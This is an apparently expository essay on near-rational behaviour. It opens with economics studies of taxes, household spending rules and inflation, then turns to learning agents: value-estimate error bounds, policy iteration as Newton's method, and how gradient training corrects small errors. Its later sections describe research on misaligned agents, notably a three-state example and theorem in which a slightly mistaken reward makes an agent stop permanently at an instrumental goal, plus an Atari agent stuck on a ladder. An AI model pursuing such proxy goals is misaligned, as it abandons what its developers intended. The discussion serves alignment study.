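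The gain from responding correctly to a tax change can be small. For people earning less than $100,000, the US Tax Reform Act of 1986 raised the share of each extra dollar they kept by 15 to 20 percent. Chetty considered someone earning $100,000 with a true labour supply elasticity of 0.5. This person would have to earn $13,000 more before tax to reach the new optimum, but would be only $1,000 a year better off after subtracting the burden of the extra work. Finding that much extra work could easily cost more than $1,000 in the first year. Someone earning $200,000 faced a larger tax change and would lose $4,500 a year by ignoring it, nearly 3 percent of net earnings.

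Studies of the reform found short-run responses only among top earners, as one would expect if people correct large losses and ignore small ones. However, Chetty thinks the large responses of top earners most likely reflect changes in how they reported their income, not in how much they worked. Reporting income differently may also be easier than finding more work, so top earners may have differed from others in how easily they could respond as well as in how much they stood to gain.

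Better evidence comes from the decision whether to work at all. Someone who already has a job gets most of the benefit of a tax cut without doing anything, since they keep more of what they already earn. If they don't adjust their hours, they miss only the second-order gain. Someone without a job gets nothing from the tax cut unless they take one, so for a person who was undecided about whether to work, the loss from failing to respond is first order. In Chetty's model, if people tolerate a loss of 1 percent and the elasticity is 1, the number of people who work can be off by only about 1 percent, compared with 14 percent for a quantity that each person can vary freely.

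Chetty estimates that ignoring many US tax changes when deciding whether to work would cost people 5 to 10 percent of their income. Studies consistently detect effects of taxes on employment rates but almost none on the hours of people who have jobs. Researchers commonly interpreted this to mean that people care more about whether they work than about how long. Chetty's calculations suggest that the underlying elasticities may be similar, at about 0.25 for employment and 0.33 for hours, but that most of the response in hours doesn't appear because people lose little by leaving their hours unchanged.

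He got the figure for hours by pooling fifteen estimates from studies of working hours and taxable income. The observed elasticities averaged only 0.15, and the two largest came from the biggest tax changes, when Iceland abolished its income tax for a year and when Sweden overhauled its tax system in 1991. A single true elasticity of 0.33 is consistent with all fifteen estimates if people tolerate losses of 0.5 percent of net earnings. If they tolerate 1 percent, any value from 0.28 to 0.54 is possible.

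Such a small tolerance reconciles the studies easily, but this is also a weakness of the explanation. Chetty doesn't measure anyone's tolerance for losses, and he assumes the rest of the model is right. Two studies might also disagree because the people in them differ, or because one is biased. The pattern across large and small tax changes supports near-rationality, but the same people did not face both.

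### Fifty dollars or ten thousand?

In late 2023, Andre, Flynn and colleagues (*Quick-Fixing*, 2024) asked each of 4,981 US households to imagine seven unexpected one-off gains and seven losses, ranging from $50 to $10,000. The households answered in random order and could not revise earlier answers. For each amount, they reported how they would change their spending and saving over the next three months. The share that goes to spending is the marginal propensity to consume, which is 1 for a household that spends the whole gain and 0 for one that saves it all.

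Andre and colleagues expected near-rational households to use a simple rule for small amounts and drop it for large ones. They illustrate the loss from such a rule with a household that lives for two periods and receives 5 percent more income than usual in the first. Its best plan is to spend half of the extra money in each period. If it spends all of it in the first, its consumption in that period is about 2.5 percent too high, and it loses the equivalent of 0.03 percent of its lifetime consumption. Saving all of it for the second period causes almost exactly the same loss. Since opposite habits can cause such similar losses, the size of the loss doesn't determine which habit a household will have.

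When the gain was $50, 74 percent of the households said that they would spend all of it or save all of it. Only 26 percent said this about a gain of $10,000. For losses, the share that would take the whole amount out of either spending or savings fell from 72 to 32 percent. Sixty-eight percent of households gave an all-or-nothing answer to both the $50 gain and the $50 loss, and these fall into four groups:

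| Rule for small amounts | Response to a $50 gain | Response to a $50 loss | Share of households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep spending fixed | Save it | Draw on savings | 14% |
| Keep saving fixed | Spend it | Cut spending | 29% |
| Protect spending | Spend it | Draw on savings | 11% |
| Protect savings | Save it | Cut spending | 14% |

As the amounts grew, households in all four groups tended to abandon their rules abruptly. Households that would spend every dollar of a small gain typically switched to spending between 25 and 60 percent of a larger one. Those that had saved everything switched to spending between 20 and 50 percent. After the switch, households from different groups behaved much alike, and they rarely went back to an all-or-nothing answer at still larger amounts.

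Shortage of cash, the usual explanation for why people spend a windfall at once, doesn't fit these answers well. Even households with liquid wealth of more than ten times the largest amount in the survey often gave all-or-nothing answers for small amounts. A household's wealth, income, spending, debt and demographic characteristics together explained 13 percent of the variation in average responses to amounts from $100 to $10,000, whereas the rule it used for $50 explained 35 percent by itself.

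Andre and colleagues then built the four rules into a model of the economy and used the amounts at which households switched to estimate what it costs them to change their behaviour. In this model, following the rules costs the average household $17 a quarter. The effect on total spending is much larger. Total spending rises more than twice as much when every household receives $250 as when 2.5 percent of households receive $10,000 each, although the total payment is the same.

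One weakness is that nobody received or lost any money. People may think less carefully about an imaginary $50 than about a real one, and all-or-nothing answers are also the easiest to type. Response errors were also common. Only 52 percent of households fit exactly one of the two expected patterns, either switching once or never using an extreme answer, although 83 percent deviated at most twice in fourteen questions. When the researchers repeated the questions a few hours later, 69 percent of households fell into the same group, compared with 24 percent if they had answered at random.

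Studies of real spending offer some support. Andre and colleagues cite evidence that people spent a larger share of small lottery winnings than of large ones, and a larger share of smaller US stimulus payments in 2008. In their own survey, the average share spent fell from 49 percent of a $100 gain to 30 percent of a $10,000 gain. But observational data cover each household's response to only one payment at one time, so they can't show whether the same household would have used a different rule for a larger payment. Kueng (2018) and Browning and Crossley (2001) had suggested that the small losses from errors might explain why people don't smooth their consumption as the theory requires.

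### Inflation too low to bother with

Inflation is a better test than one-off payments of whether people correct a repeated error, because a firm that ignores inflation when setting pay makes the same kind of error every year. Akerlof, Dickens and Perry (2000), in *Near-Rational Wage and Price Setting and the Long-Run Phillips Curve*, argue that many firms ignore inflation or give it too little weight when it is low, but take full account of it when it is high.

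Firms that give inflation too little weight may be averaging it with other factors when they set wages, so that a rise of one percentage point in expected inflation adds less than a point to wages. Workers may accept this because they misjudge how inflation affects their pay. When the economist Robert Shiller asked people to imagine that US inflation had been higher over the previous five years, only 31 percent of non-economists thought their money income would have been higher as a result.

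Firms in the model set pay using a reference wage, their estimate of what workers could earn elsewhere. A fully rational firm takes last period's average wage and adds expected inflation. A near-rational one adds only a fraction *a* of expected inflation, or none. At 3 percent inflation, a firm that ignores inflation uses a reference wage about 3 percent too low. It makes the same error in the next period but starts again from the latest average wage, so the error doesn't grow to 6 and then 9 percent.

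Akerlof and colleagues calculated how much profit such a firm gives up compared with a fully rational one. The following figures use the less favourable of their two assumptions about how labour costs vary with the wage:

| Inflation | Ignores it, demand elasticity 3 | Ignores it, demand elasticity 5 | Counts 70% of it, demand elasticity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04% | 0.12% | 0.01% |
| 2% | 0.16% | 0.50% | 0.04% |
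| 3% | 0.36% | 1.14% | 0.09% |
| 5% | 1.03% | 3.32% | 0.26% |

The loss from ignoring inflation grows almost exactly as the square of inflation, so going from 1 to 5 percent inflation multiplies it by more than 25. Giving inflation 70 percent of its proper weight avoids over 90 percent of the loss. Akerlof and colleagues point out that demand shocks lead a typical firm to change its size by roughly 10 percent a year, and that failing to adjust to one of these shocks would cost it 10 percent of its profits. Responding to demand is therefore more urgent for its managers than accounting for 2 percent inflation.

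Each firm in the model tolerates losses from near-rational behaviour up to a certain share of its profits, then switches to fully rational behaviour. These limits vary between firms, so more firms switch as inflation rises. At moderate inflation, near-rational firms set lower wages, and therefore lower prices, than rational ones would. A given amount of money then buys more goods, so firms employ more people. Unemployment is at its natural rate, the level it would have if every firm were rational, both at zero inflation, when firms have no inflation to ignore, and at high inflation, when they all take it fully into account. With one set of plausible numbers, unemployment is lowest at 2.6 percent inflation, where it is 1.7 percentage points below the natural rate.

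To test the model, Akerlof and colleagues estimated Phillips curves, equations that relate wage or price inflation to unemployment and expected inflation. If firms take full account of expected inflation, its coefficient should be 1. They compared 77 quarters of low inflation in the United States between 1954 and 1999, when it averaged 2.0 percent, with 77 quarters of high inflation, when it averaged 6.3 percent. Using surveys of the inflation that people expected, they found these average coefficients across several hundred versions of the equations:

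| What the equation explains | Low inflation | High inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Wage growth | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Price inflation | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Economists often use past inflation as a stand-in for expected inflation. A low coefficient on past inflation might then mean only that people reasonably expected a rise in inflation to be temporary. The surveys measure expectations directly, so the estimates show how strongly wages and prices respond to the inflation people say they expect. Noise in the surveys could still bias the coefficients toward zero, but Akerlof and colleagues calculated that this bias would be stronger in the high-inflation periods, which would work against their result.

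Akerlof and colleagues also estimated the full model, in which the coefficient can rise gradually with past inflation. In four main versions, it was between 0.19 and about 0.5 at zero inflation. It passed 0.95 by 4 percent inflation in three of them, but only at about 6.5 percent in the version for consumer prices. Unemployment was lowest at inflation rates between 1.6 and 3.4 percent. They could not tell from these estimates how large a loss firms tolerate, because a firm with strong competitors and a high tolerance for losses looks much like one with weak competitors and a low tolerance in the data, and they could not estimate the two influences separately.

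Their evidence that individual firms ignore inflation is weaker. They write that they know of "no strong evidence either for or against" the idea. They asked pay professionals to make hypothetical pay decisions in a questionnaire, and the answers implied that a one-point rise in consumer price inflation adds about 0.74 points to a firm's wages. The estimate was so imprecise that they could not rule out a full one-point response.

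### Could something else explain the pattern?

In his published comment on the paper, Truman Bewley, an economist who had interviewed many employers about pay, accepted the statistical pattern but offered another reason for it. Most firms have a pay scale, and most employees move up it each year as they gain experience. Suppose a typical worker gets a 4 percent raise this way. With inflation at 2 percent, the worker is still better off than last year, and the firm doesn't need to raise the whole scale. With inflation at 7 percent, living standards fall, employees become angry, and the firm has to respond. Wages would then respond weakly to low inflation and strongly to high inflation even if every manager followed inflation closely and made no errors.

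Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, found the tests of a changing coefficient fairly favourable but disputed parts of the theory. He argued that in an ordinary labour market, a firm that underestimates the effect of inflation will think labour costs more in real terms than it does and so hire fewer people, which is the opposite of what Akerlof and colleagues need. He also noted that people can overestimate inflation. Official statistics adjust prices for improvements in quality, so a better car at a higher price may not count as inflation, but ordinary buyers see only the higher price.

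Blinder's most important objection was that firms and workers in the model can ignore inflation forever if it stays at 2 percent, because only higher inflation makes them drop their error. He thought workers should eventually notice that their neighbours at other firms earn slightly more. The small losses also accumulate. A firm with a demand elasticity of 3 that loses 0.16 percent of its profits each year at 2 percent inflation will have lost about 3 percent of a year's profits after twenty years. Chetty makes a similar point about the 1986 tax reform. The worker who could gain $1,000 would gain it every year, so they might wait to adjust until a year when changing jobs was easier, and a study covering three years would miss the response.

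Bigger changes are also easier to notice, which makes it hard to tell whether people knowingly leave a small error alone or are unaware of it. Akerlof and colleagues cite research in which people don't perceive something until it becomes salient enough. The economist Christopher Sims suggested in the discussion that people can process only a limited flow of information and react slowly to signals that aren't important to them. Telling people about an error might be enough to correct it if they simply haven't noticed it, but should change little if they leave it alone because the stakes are small.

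Chetty's bounds are designed to cover both explanations, since they apply to people who misperceive a price and to people who know it but find it costly to adjust. Andre and colleagues come closer to separating the two, because they told every household in their survey exactly how much it had gained or lost. Households still used simple rules for small amounts, so they can't have overlooked the change, though they may not have known the best response. In a further survey, households that gave all-or-nothing answers were much less likely to say that they would consider the decision carefully. Small stakes may therefore reduce the effort people put into working out the best choice, in which case low stakes and poor information are parts of the same explanation.

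Cost-of-living clauses, which raise wages automatically with prices, provide a rare case in which the stakes rose and then fell. They covered about a quarter of US workers in collective bargaining in the late 1960s, about 60 percent in the inflationary decade from 1975 to 1985, and 40 percent by 1990. Olivier Blanchard pointed out in the discussion that if the main obstacle had been the fixed cost of learning how such clauses work, unions and firms would have had no reason to drop them after learning. The decline fits better with an incentive that is strong only while inflation is high. Akerlof and colleagues caution that inflation also varies more when it is high, so the clauses may have served partly as insurance.

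## When is a small error not cheap?

The firms and households in these studies lost little by using rules of thumb because the rules were nearly right and payoffs changed smoothly around the best choice. If either condition fails, the quadratic formula can fail too. An error that looks just as small may then cause a first-order loss, or it may cause no loss for a while and then a large one all at once.

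### A rule that is already wrong

Suppose a rule is already off by d when a further error δ arrives in the same direction. The loss rises from ½hd² to ½h(d + δ)², so the new error adds

hdδ + ½hδ²

The hdδ term is proportional to δ, so the extra loss is first order. If the two errors have opposite signs, hdδ is negative, and a small new error brings a first-order gain.

A limit on the available choices can have the same effect as an old error. If a regulator caps the price at 50 for the hypothetical firm whose best price is 60, the firm's best legal price is 50, which earns it 1,500. If it charges 49 by mistake, it earns 1,479 and loses 21. Without the cap, charging 59 instead of 60 would have lost it only 1. Profit is still rising with price at the cap, so charging slightly less than the cap causes a first-order loss.

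Several stale valuations can also affect the same choice. Suppose an agent's choice depends on ten stored estimates, each wrong enough to shift the choice by 1. With h = 2, any one of these errors alone would cause a loss of 1. If all ten shift the choice in the same direction, the loss is 100 rather than 10. If five shift it in each direction, they cancel and the loss is zero.

The gain from correcting one estimate therefore depends on the others. If each correction costs 10, an owner with only one stale estimate would leave it alone. An owner with ten that push the same way gains 19 from the first correction, 17 from the second, and so on. This owner would correct five and stop, because a sixth correction would gain only 9.

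### A payoff with a kink or a jump

Akerlof and Yellen's argument requires the payoff to vary smoothly with the choice that stays fixed. They gave the perfectly competitive firm as an exception, because when every firm sells the same thing, buyers go to whichever is cheapest.

Imagine a wheat farm in a market where the price is 50 per tonne. Growing q tonnes costs ½q², so each extra tonne costs more than the last. The farm makes its highest profit, 1,250, by growing 50 tonnes. Assume it plans its harvest around what it expects to sell.

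| The farm's mistake | Profit | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,250 | 0 |
| Charges 51 | 0 | 1,250 |
| Charges 49 | 1,200.5 | 49.5 |
| Charges 49.5 | 1,225.1 | 24.9 |
| Charges 50 but grows 48 tonnes | 1,248 | 2 |
| Charges 50 but grows 49 tonnes | 1,249.5 | 0.5 |

If the farm charges more than the market price, it loses every buyer, however small the difference. If it charges less, it gives up money on every tonne for no gain, since it could already sell all the wheat it wanted. Halving the underpricing only halves the loss. But profit has a smooth peak as the size of the harvest varies, so halving an error in the harvest quarters the loss. Jones and Stock could find near-rational behaviour in competitive markets because the firms in their model made errors in hiring and not in pricing.

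A kink also narrows the range of errors that a correction cost can keep in place. If each unit of error loses k, the correction threshold is c/k instead of √(2c/h). The farm loses about 50 for each unit of underpricing, so a correction cost of 10 would keep only errors of up to 0.2 in place, compared with 3.2 for the firm with the smooth profit curve. Cutting the correction cost by a factor of 100 would narrow the farm's range by the same factor, but the firm's by only a factor of 10.

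But a kink makes a wrong valuation less likely to lead to a wrong action. If the farm thinks an extra tonne costs 2 less to grow than it does, it will grow 52 tonnes but still think 50 is the best price. The kink makes pricing errors expensive for the farm, but it also means that only a very large misjudgement would cause one.

### Choices that can't vary by degrees

Many choices are between a few separate options, where a wrong valuation has no effect until it reverses their ranking. Suppose one route is worth 10 to an agent and another is worth 9. If the agent overvalues the worse route by 0.9, it still takes the better one and loses nothing. If it overvalues the worse route by 1.1, it takes that route and loses 1. It would still lose only 1 if it overvalued that route by 5.

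Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2026), in *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control*, credit Farahmand with applying this observation to learning agents. When the best action is much better than the next best, an agent can always choose it even with fairly inaccurate estimates. Researchers call the difference between the two an action gap. Wang and colleagues point out that a continuous range of actions has no such gap, because some actions are always almost as good as the best one.

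An error can make an agent choose the worse of two options only if it is at least as large as the difference in their values, so the loss from a single choice can't exceed the error. An agent that chooses repeatedly can lose much more in total, because one reversed ranking may change where it spends the rest of its time.

### An agent that stops at the means

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, constructed a small world in which this happens. It has three states:

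- In the common state, the reward is 0. If the agent tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε in each period.
- In the instrumental goal, the reward is −1. The agent can stay there for as long as it likes or move on.
- In the terminal goal, the reward is a large number M. The agent then goes back to the common state.

Take M = 100 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves on takes an average of 102 periods to complete a round, with 100 in the common state and one in each of the other two. It earns 100 − 1 = 99 per round, or about 0.97 per period, which is the best possible average. An agent that reaches the instrumental goal and stays there averages −1, the worst possible.

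Now suppose that the agent mistakenly treats each period in the instrumental goal as worth b instead of −1. By its own accounting, it earns b per period if it stays and (100 + b)/102 per period if it keeps making rounds. Staying looks better once b exceeds 100/101, or about 0.99. For other values of M and ε, the threshold is

b > M/(1/ε + 1)

As b rises from −1 to 0.99, the agent's behaviour doesn't change and its true average reward stays at 0.97. Just above 0.99, the agent stops permanently at the instrumental goal, and its true average reward falls to −1. Until then, nobody could tell from its behaviour or reward how close b was to the threshold. An error that doesn't lower the reward also gives the agent's owner no reason to correct it and doesn't increase the training loss.

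The agent can tolerate a much larger error in the other direction. It gives up on the terminal goal only if b is below −100, so that a full round seems to earn less than 0. It then remains in the common state, and its true average is 0. All values of b between −100 and 0.99 therefore lead to the best behaviour, but the correct value, −1, is very close to the upper end of this range.

Whether the error at the threshold is small depends on the comparison. It is 1.99, which is only 2 percent of the reward at the terminal goal but about twice the best average reward. With M kept at 100, other values of ε give these figures:

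| ε | b at which the agent stays | Error in b at that point | Best true average | Fall in true average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.09 | 10.09 | 8.25 | 9.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.97 | 1.97 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

The average reward never falls by more than the error, because the agent leaves the better behaviour only if the imaginary reward makes up for everything it gives up, and it can collect that imaginary reward at most once per period. The outcome is still severe, since the agent goes from the best possible average to the worst. A small error can do this because the agent can rarely reach the large reward. Spread over the long wait in the common state, the reward of 100 is worth less than 1 per period, so a reward of 1 that is always available can compete with it.

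### What does the theorem cover?

Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result about the same three states, for a reward function that mixes up how good a state is in itself with how good it is as a step towards something else. They measure the second quantity by the state's value, meaning how much more reward than the long-run average the agent can expect from there onwards. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the instrumental goal is almost as valuable as the terminal goal, since their values are about 97 and 99 higher than the common state's.

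The mistaken reward is a weighted average, up to a change of scale:

mistaken reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

The weight β is the degree of conflation. The theorem is that for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, an agent that maximises the mistaken reward gets a true average of −1 if M is large enough and ε small enough. For a conflation of at least 5 percent, the proof requires M above 3,600 and ε below about 0.017. These bounds are much stricter than necessary. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a conflation of just over 2 percent is enough to produce the same result.

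The theorem starts with an error of a given size and then shows that there is a world in which that error is disastrous. This order matters because, in any one such world, a small enough conflation does no harm. When M = 100 and ε = 0.01, for example, a conflation of 1 percent would leave the agent's behaviour unchanged.

Conflation can arise when developers train an agent on a reward function learned from people's choices. Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A common method of learning rewards assumes that people compare only the rewards they collect along the way, but people also consider where each option leads. If they compare single steps with those consequences in mind, the method learns the value function instead of the reward, even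 with unlimited data. Conflation is then 100 percent, and with ε = 0.01 the agent stops at the instrumental goal for any M above about 1.01. If people compare longer sequences of steps, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

Marklund and colleagues say that their theorem applies only to the three-state world, and that their exact definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings. They expect trouble more widely in environments where some states offer high reward but the agent can't visit them often, while others are easy to revisit and have high value but give rewards well below the average.

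Marklund and colleagues take their best empirical example from an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who trained agents to play Atari games using learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In the version of their paper published in 2026, Marklund and colleagues add that a video shows high learned reward as the agent moves up the ladder, which suggests conflation. This is a plausible after-the-fact reading of one case, but nobody varied the degree of conflation to see when the agent would get stuck.

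The theorem is about an agent that optimises a wrong reward, whereas an agent with a stale valuation has the right reward but a wrong estimate of what a state leads to. Suppose an agent in the three-state world plans one step ahead with correct rewards but overestimates the value of the instrumental goal. The terminal goal's value is higher by 1.97, so staying looks better if the overestimate is more than 1.97. This threshold is almost the same as before.

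An agent with correct rewards can recover from overestimating an instrumental goal. It receives −1 in every period that it stays, so if it keeps updating its estimates, it will lower its estimate of the goal until moving on looks better. An agent with the wrong reward gets no such correction, because it records a gain each time. Planning further ahead also helps an agent with correct rewards. If it looks ten steps ahead, it counts ten periods of real losses before it reaches the state whose value it overestimates, so it can tolerate an error roughly ten times as large.

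### How much can a wrong estimate cost at worst?

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, give a general limit on the loss for agents that know their rewards but have slightly wrong estimates of value. The agent cares less about later rewards, and multiplies them by a discount factor γ, which is below 1, for each period of delay. Its estimate of every state's value is within e of the truth. In each state it takes the action that looks best given the next reward and its estimate of where the action leads. Compared with an agent that always acts optimally, it then loses at most

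2γe/(1 − γ)

The proof starts from the state where the loss is greatest. There, the estimates can overstate the value of the chosen action by at most γe and understate that of the best action by at most γe, so the agent loses at most 2γe by choosing wrongly once. If L is the maximum loss, the agent loses at most L again from the next state onwards, discounted by γ. L is therefore at most 2γe + γL, which rearranges to the formula. If the agent's estimates of the rewards are also wrong, by up to α, the bound rises to (2γe + 2α)/(1 − γ).

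This bound is linear in e, so halving the error halves it. The following example shows that no quadratic bound could replace it in general. An agent can stay where it is and lose 1.79 per period, or leave and lose nothing, then or later. Both states have a true value of 0, because the agent can avoid all further losses from either one. But the agent overvalues its present state by 1 and undervalues the other by 1. With γ = 0.9, staying looks worth −1.79 + 0.9 = −0.89, and leaving looks worth −0.9. The agent therefore stays, makes the same comparison every period, and loses a discounted total of 17.9, just under the bound of 18.

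If both errors were half as large, the agent would leave at once and lose nothing. The loss in this problem is therefore zero up to a threshold and then jumps almost to the bound, rather than growing in proportion to the error.

Singh and Yee present the bound as reassurance that small errors can't have arbitrarily bad effects, but they add warnings. The bound doesn't establish whether an agent will learn good estimates. It also weakens as γ approaches 1. With e = 1, it is 18 for γ = 0.9 and 198 for γ = 0.99.

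They also warn that a small loss of discounted reward doesn't always mean the agent nearly succeeded. Suppose an agent's only task is to reach a goal worth 100, which takes 50 periods. With γ = 0.9, that goal is worth only about 0.5 at the start, so an agent that never reaches it loses only that much discounted reward, even though it has failed completely.

### When planning squares the error

In smooth problems, an agent that plans with a wrong value estimate can do much better than this bound. The reason lies in policy iteration, a standard way of solving such problems that repeatedly works out what each state is worth under the current policy, then changes the policy to choose the actions that look best given those values. Puterman and Brumelle (1979), in *On the Convergence of Policy Iteration in Stationary Dynamic Programming*, showed that policy iteration is equivalent to Newton's method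 applied to the equation that the optimal values must satisfy.

Newton's method solves an equation by drawing the tangent to a curve at the current guess and taking the point where the tangent solves the equation as the next guess. The curve bends away from the tangent by an amount proportional to the square of the distance from the current guess. Near a solution of a smooth equation, each step therefore leaves an error roughly proportional to the square of the previous one.

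A hypothetical machine earns its owner 3 per year before maintenance. Without maintenance, it has a 0.6 chance of surviving the year. Raising that chance to s costs 25(s − 0.6)² per year. The owner does best with s = 0.8, which costs 1 per year. The machine then nets 2 per year and lasts five years on average, so it is worth 10.

Suppose that the owner has a stale valuation of 12. Someone who thinks the machine is worth 12 will pay for s = 0.84, which costs 1.44. The machine now earns only 1.56 per year but lasts 6.25 years, so it is really worth 9.75. The valuation was wrong by 2, and acting on it lost the owner 0.25. For an error of e, the formula is

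loss = e²/(20 − 2e)

An error of 1 lowers the machine's worth by less than 0.06. If the owner notices that the machine is worth 9.75 under this plan and uses that value to choose the maintenance again, its worth rises to 9.997. Another round leaves it less than a millionth below 10. Newton's method produces exactly the same numbers from a starting guess of 12.

For any fixed level of maintenance, the machine's worth today is a straight-line function of its worth next year. The best level for each possible worth next year is the one whose line is highest there, and these highest points form a smooth curve. The line for the level that looks best at 12 touches the curve at 12, so it is the tangent there. The machine's worth under that level is the point on the line where worth today equals worth next year, and solving for that point is a Newton step.

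### Why the two results don't conflict

Now suppose the owner can't freely choose the level of maintenance and has to buy one of two service contracts. The cheaper one costs 1 and gives s = 0.8, and the more expensive one costs 2.25 and gives s = 0.9. The machine is still worth 10 with the cheaper contract, but only 7.5 with the more expensive one. The more expensive contract looks better to anyone who values the machine at more than 12.5.

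| Error in the valuation | Loss with any level of maintenance | Loss with two contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2.4 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 2.6 | 0.46 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.5 |

The owner with a free choice loses a little from every error, while the owner with two contracts loses nothing until the error reaches 2.5. Beyond that point, the owner with two contracts loses more than five times as much as the owner with a free choice. When the options are separate, the highest lines form a curve with corners, and Newton's method squares the error only where the curve is smooth.

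Singh and Yee's linear bound limits the loss that an error of a given size could cause in the worst possible problem. For any error, however small, there is some problem in which two options are just close enough for that error to reverse them. The Newton result concerns a single smooth problem, in which the loss shrinks quadratically as the error does. The linear bound still holds in smooth problems, but the actual loss is far below it when the error is small.

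Duan and Wainwright (2024), in *Taming "data-hungry" reinforcement learning?*, proved a quadratic bound for learning agents whose estimates come from limited data. Their conditions require, roughly, that a small change in the agent's policy causes only a proportionally small change in the states it later visits. For instance, a slightly wrong push on a robot's arm should not throw the arm far off course. The loss then depends on the error in the estimates multiplied by the difference between the states the agent visits and those an optimal agent would visit. That difference is also proportional to the error, so the product is proportional to the error squared. The result applies only to estimates already close to the right ones.

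They illustrated it with Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They trained agents on between about 36,000 and 442,000 recorded observations, with 80 trials at each size. Estimation errors usually shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, so when the data quadrupled, a loss proportional to the error would fall by half and a loss proportional to the squared error would fall to a quarter. At the larger sample sizes, the measured loss fell almost exactly in proportion to the squared error.

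A smooth payoff and a free choice of action are still not enough, because the error has to be smooth as well. Wang and colleagues measure how much an agent's error differs between neighbouring actions. Suppose that an action a really pays 100 − a², so a = 0 is best:

- If the agent overvalues every action by 5, it still chooses 0 and loses nothing.
- If the overvaluation rises steadily, by 0.2 for each unit of a, the agent chooses 0.1 and loses 0.01.
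- If the agent overvalues only the action a = 1, by 1.1, it chooses that action and loses 1.

In the last case, the loss is first order even though the payoff is smooth, because the agent chooses the one action with a misleading estimate. Wang and colleagues give a single formula that bounds the loss linearly for rough errors and quadratically for errors that vary smoothly. They verify that errors are smooth enough for the quadratic bound in examples from inventory control and service allocation, but a neural network's errors may not be. In those examples, the planner knows how the system works and has to estimate only random factors such as demand.

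It may also be hard to tell whether a real problem is smooth enough. *Approximate Midpoint Policy Iteration for Linear Quadratic Control* (2020) notes that conditions for Newton's method to converge in general control problems are known but "may be difficult or impossible to verify in practice".

When an agent faces many decisions, its total loss can grow smoothly with the error even if each decision is between separate options. An agent might face 1,000 choices between two options, with the gaps in value spread evenly between 0 and 10. If it overvalues the worse option by 1 each time, it gets about 100 choices wrong and loses an average of 0.5 on each, for a total of 50. If it overvalues the worse option by 2, it gets about 200 wrong and loses an average of 1 on each, for a total of 200. Doubling the error quadruples the total loss, as with a smooth payoff, because a small error reverses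 only choices between options of similar value. Wang and colleagues' bounds similarly depend on how often the agent meets states in which good and bad actions are hard to tell apart. This averaging fails when one choice determines most of what follows, as it does for an agent deciding whether to leave the instrumental goal.

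## Does gradient training leave small errors alone?

A firm keeps a slightly outdated price because a small change costs as much as a large one. Gradient descent has no comparable barrier to small corrections. Each step computes the gradient for every parameter and updates them all together, so removing one more small error takes no extra work.

Take a single parameter with an error of δ and a training loss of ½hδ². The slope of this loss is hδ. A training step moves the parameter against the slope by η times hδ, where η is the learning rate, a small number that the developers choose. After one step, the error is

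δ − ηhδ = (1 − ηh)δ

Every step therefore removes the same fraction of the error, ηh, however small the error is. The loss is second order, but the training pressure is first order. An error of 0.001 causes a millionth of the loss that an error of 1 does, yet both halve in the same number of steps. That number depends on the curvature. With η = 0.01:

| Curvature h | Part of the error removed per step | Steps to halve the error |
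|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 69 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 693 |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | about 6,900 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001% | about 693,000 |

Gradient training is slow to correct an error where the loss has low curvature, whatever the error's size. Low curvature and small errors are easy to confuse because both make the loss small. An error of 0.01 at curvature 1 and an error of 1 at curvature 0.0001 both cause a loss of 0.00005. A firm that would have to pay 0.001 to correct either error would leave both in place, whereas training halves the first in 69 steps and the second in about 693,000.

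### Situations that training rarely reaches

Some valuations affect an agent's behaviour only in certain situations. If such a situation makes up a fraction p of training, the average loss from the error is p × ½hδ², so the effective curvature falls from h to ph. With h = 1 and a situation that comes up once in 10,000 steps, the error takes about 69 encounters to halve, or about 693,000 steps.

The same factor appears in the exact gradient for a common type of agent, which scores each action and chooses higher-scoring actions more often. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), the gradient for an action's score in a given situation is, apart from a constant, the product of how often the agent reaches the situation, how likely it is to choose the action there, and the action's advantage, meaning how much more reward it brings than the agent's average in that situation. *Provable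 Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) derives the same product for training in which a program checks the answers, with the expected number of visits to the situation as the first factor.

An agent's behaviour partly determines how often it reaches a situation. If it overvalues one of two routes and never takes the other, it gets no experience of that route during training, so its mistaken estimates there remain unchanged.

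Training can correct a rare error as quickly as a common one if the rare error loses enough reward. If mistakes in the one-in-10,000 situation lose 10,000 times as much reward as the same mistakes elsewhere, the error again halves in 69 steps. Only reward lost during training has this effect, so an error that will have serious consequences only after training gets no extra correction.

### What can keep an error in place?

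The simplest possibility is that training ends too soon. After T steps, about e^(−ηhT) of the original error remains, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature. With η = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, practically none of the error remains at a curvature of 1, but 37 percent remains at 0.01 and 99 percent at 0.0001.

Errors that survive a long training run reduce the training reward only slightly. An error that has shrunk to δ still causes a loss of ½hδ², where h is the curvature. This loss is largest at an intermediate curvature, h = 1/(2ηT), because training removes the error at high curvature and the error hardly matters at very low curvature. In this example, that h is 0.005, and an original error of 1 still causes a loss of about 0.0009. The trained agent therefore looks near-rational in this respect. Unlike a firm that has decided a correction isn't worthwhile, however, it would lose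 these errors too if training continued.

A second possibility is that the best value keeps moving. As an agent improves at its tasks, for instance, spare resources may gradually become less useful to it. If the best value moves by v per step, the error grows until each step removes as much as the movement adds. This happens when ηhδ = v, so the parameter lags by

v/(ηh)

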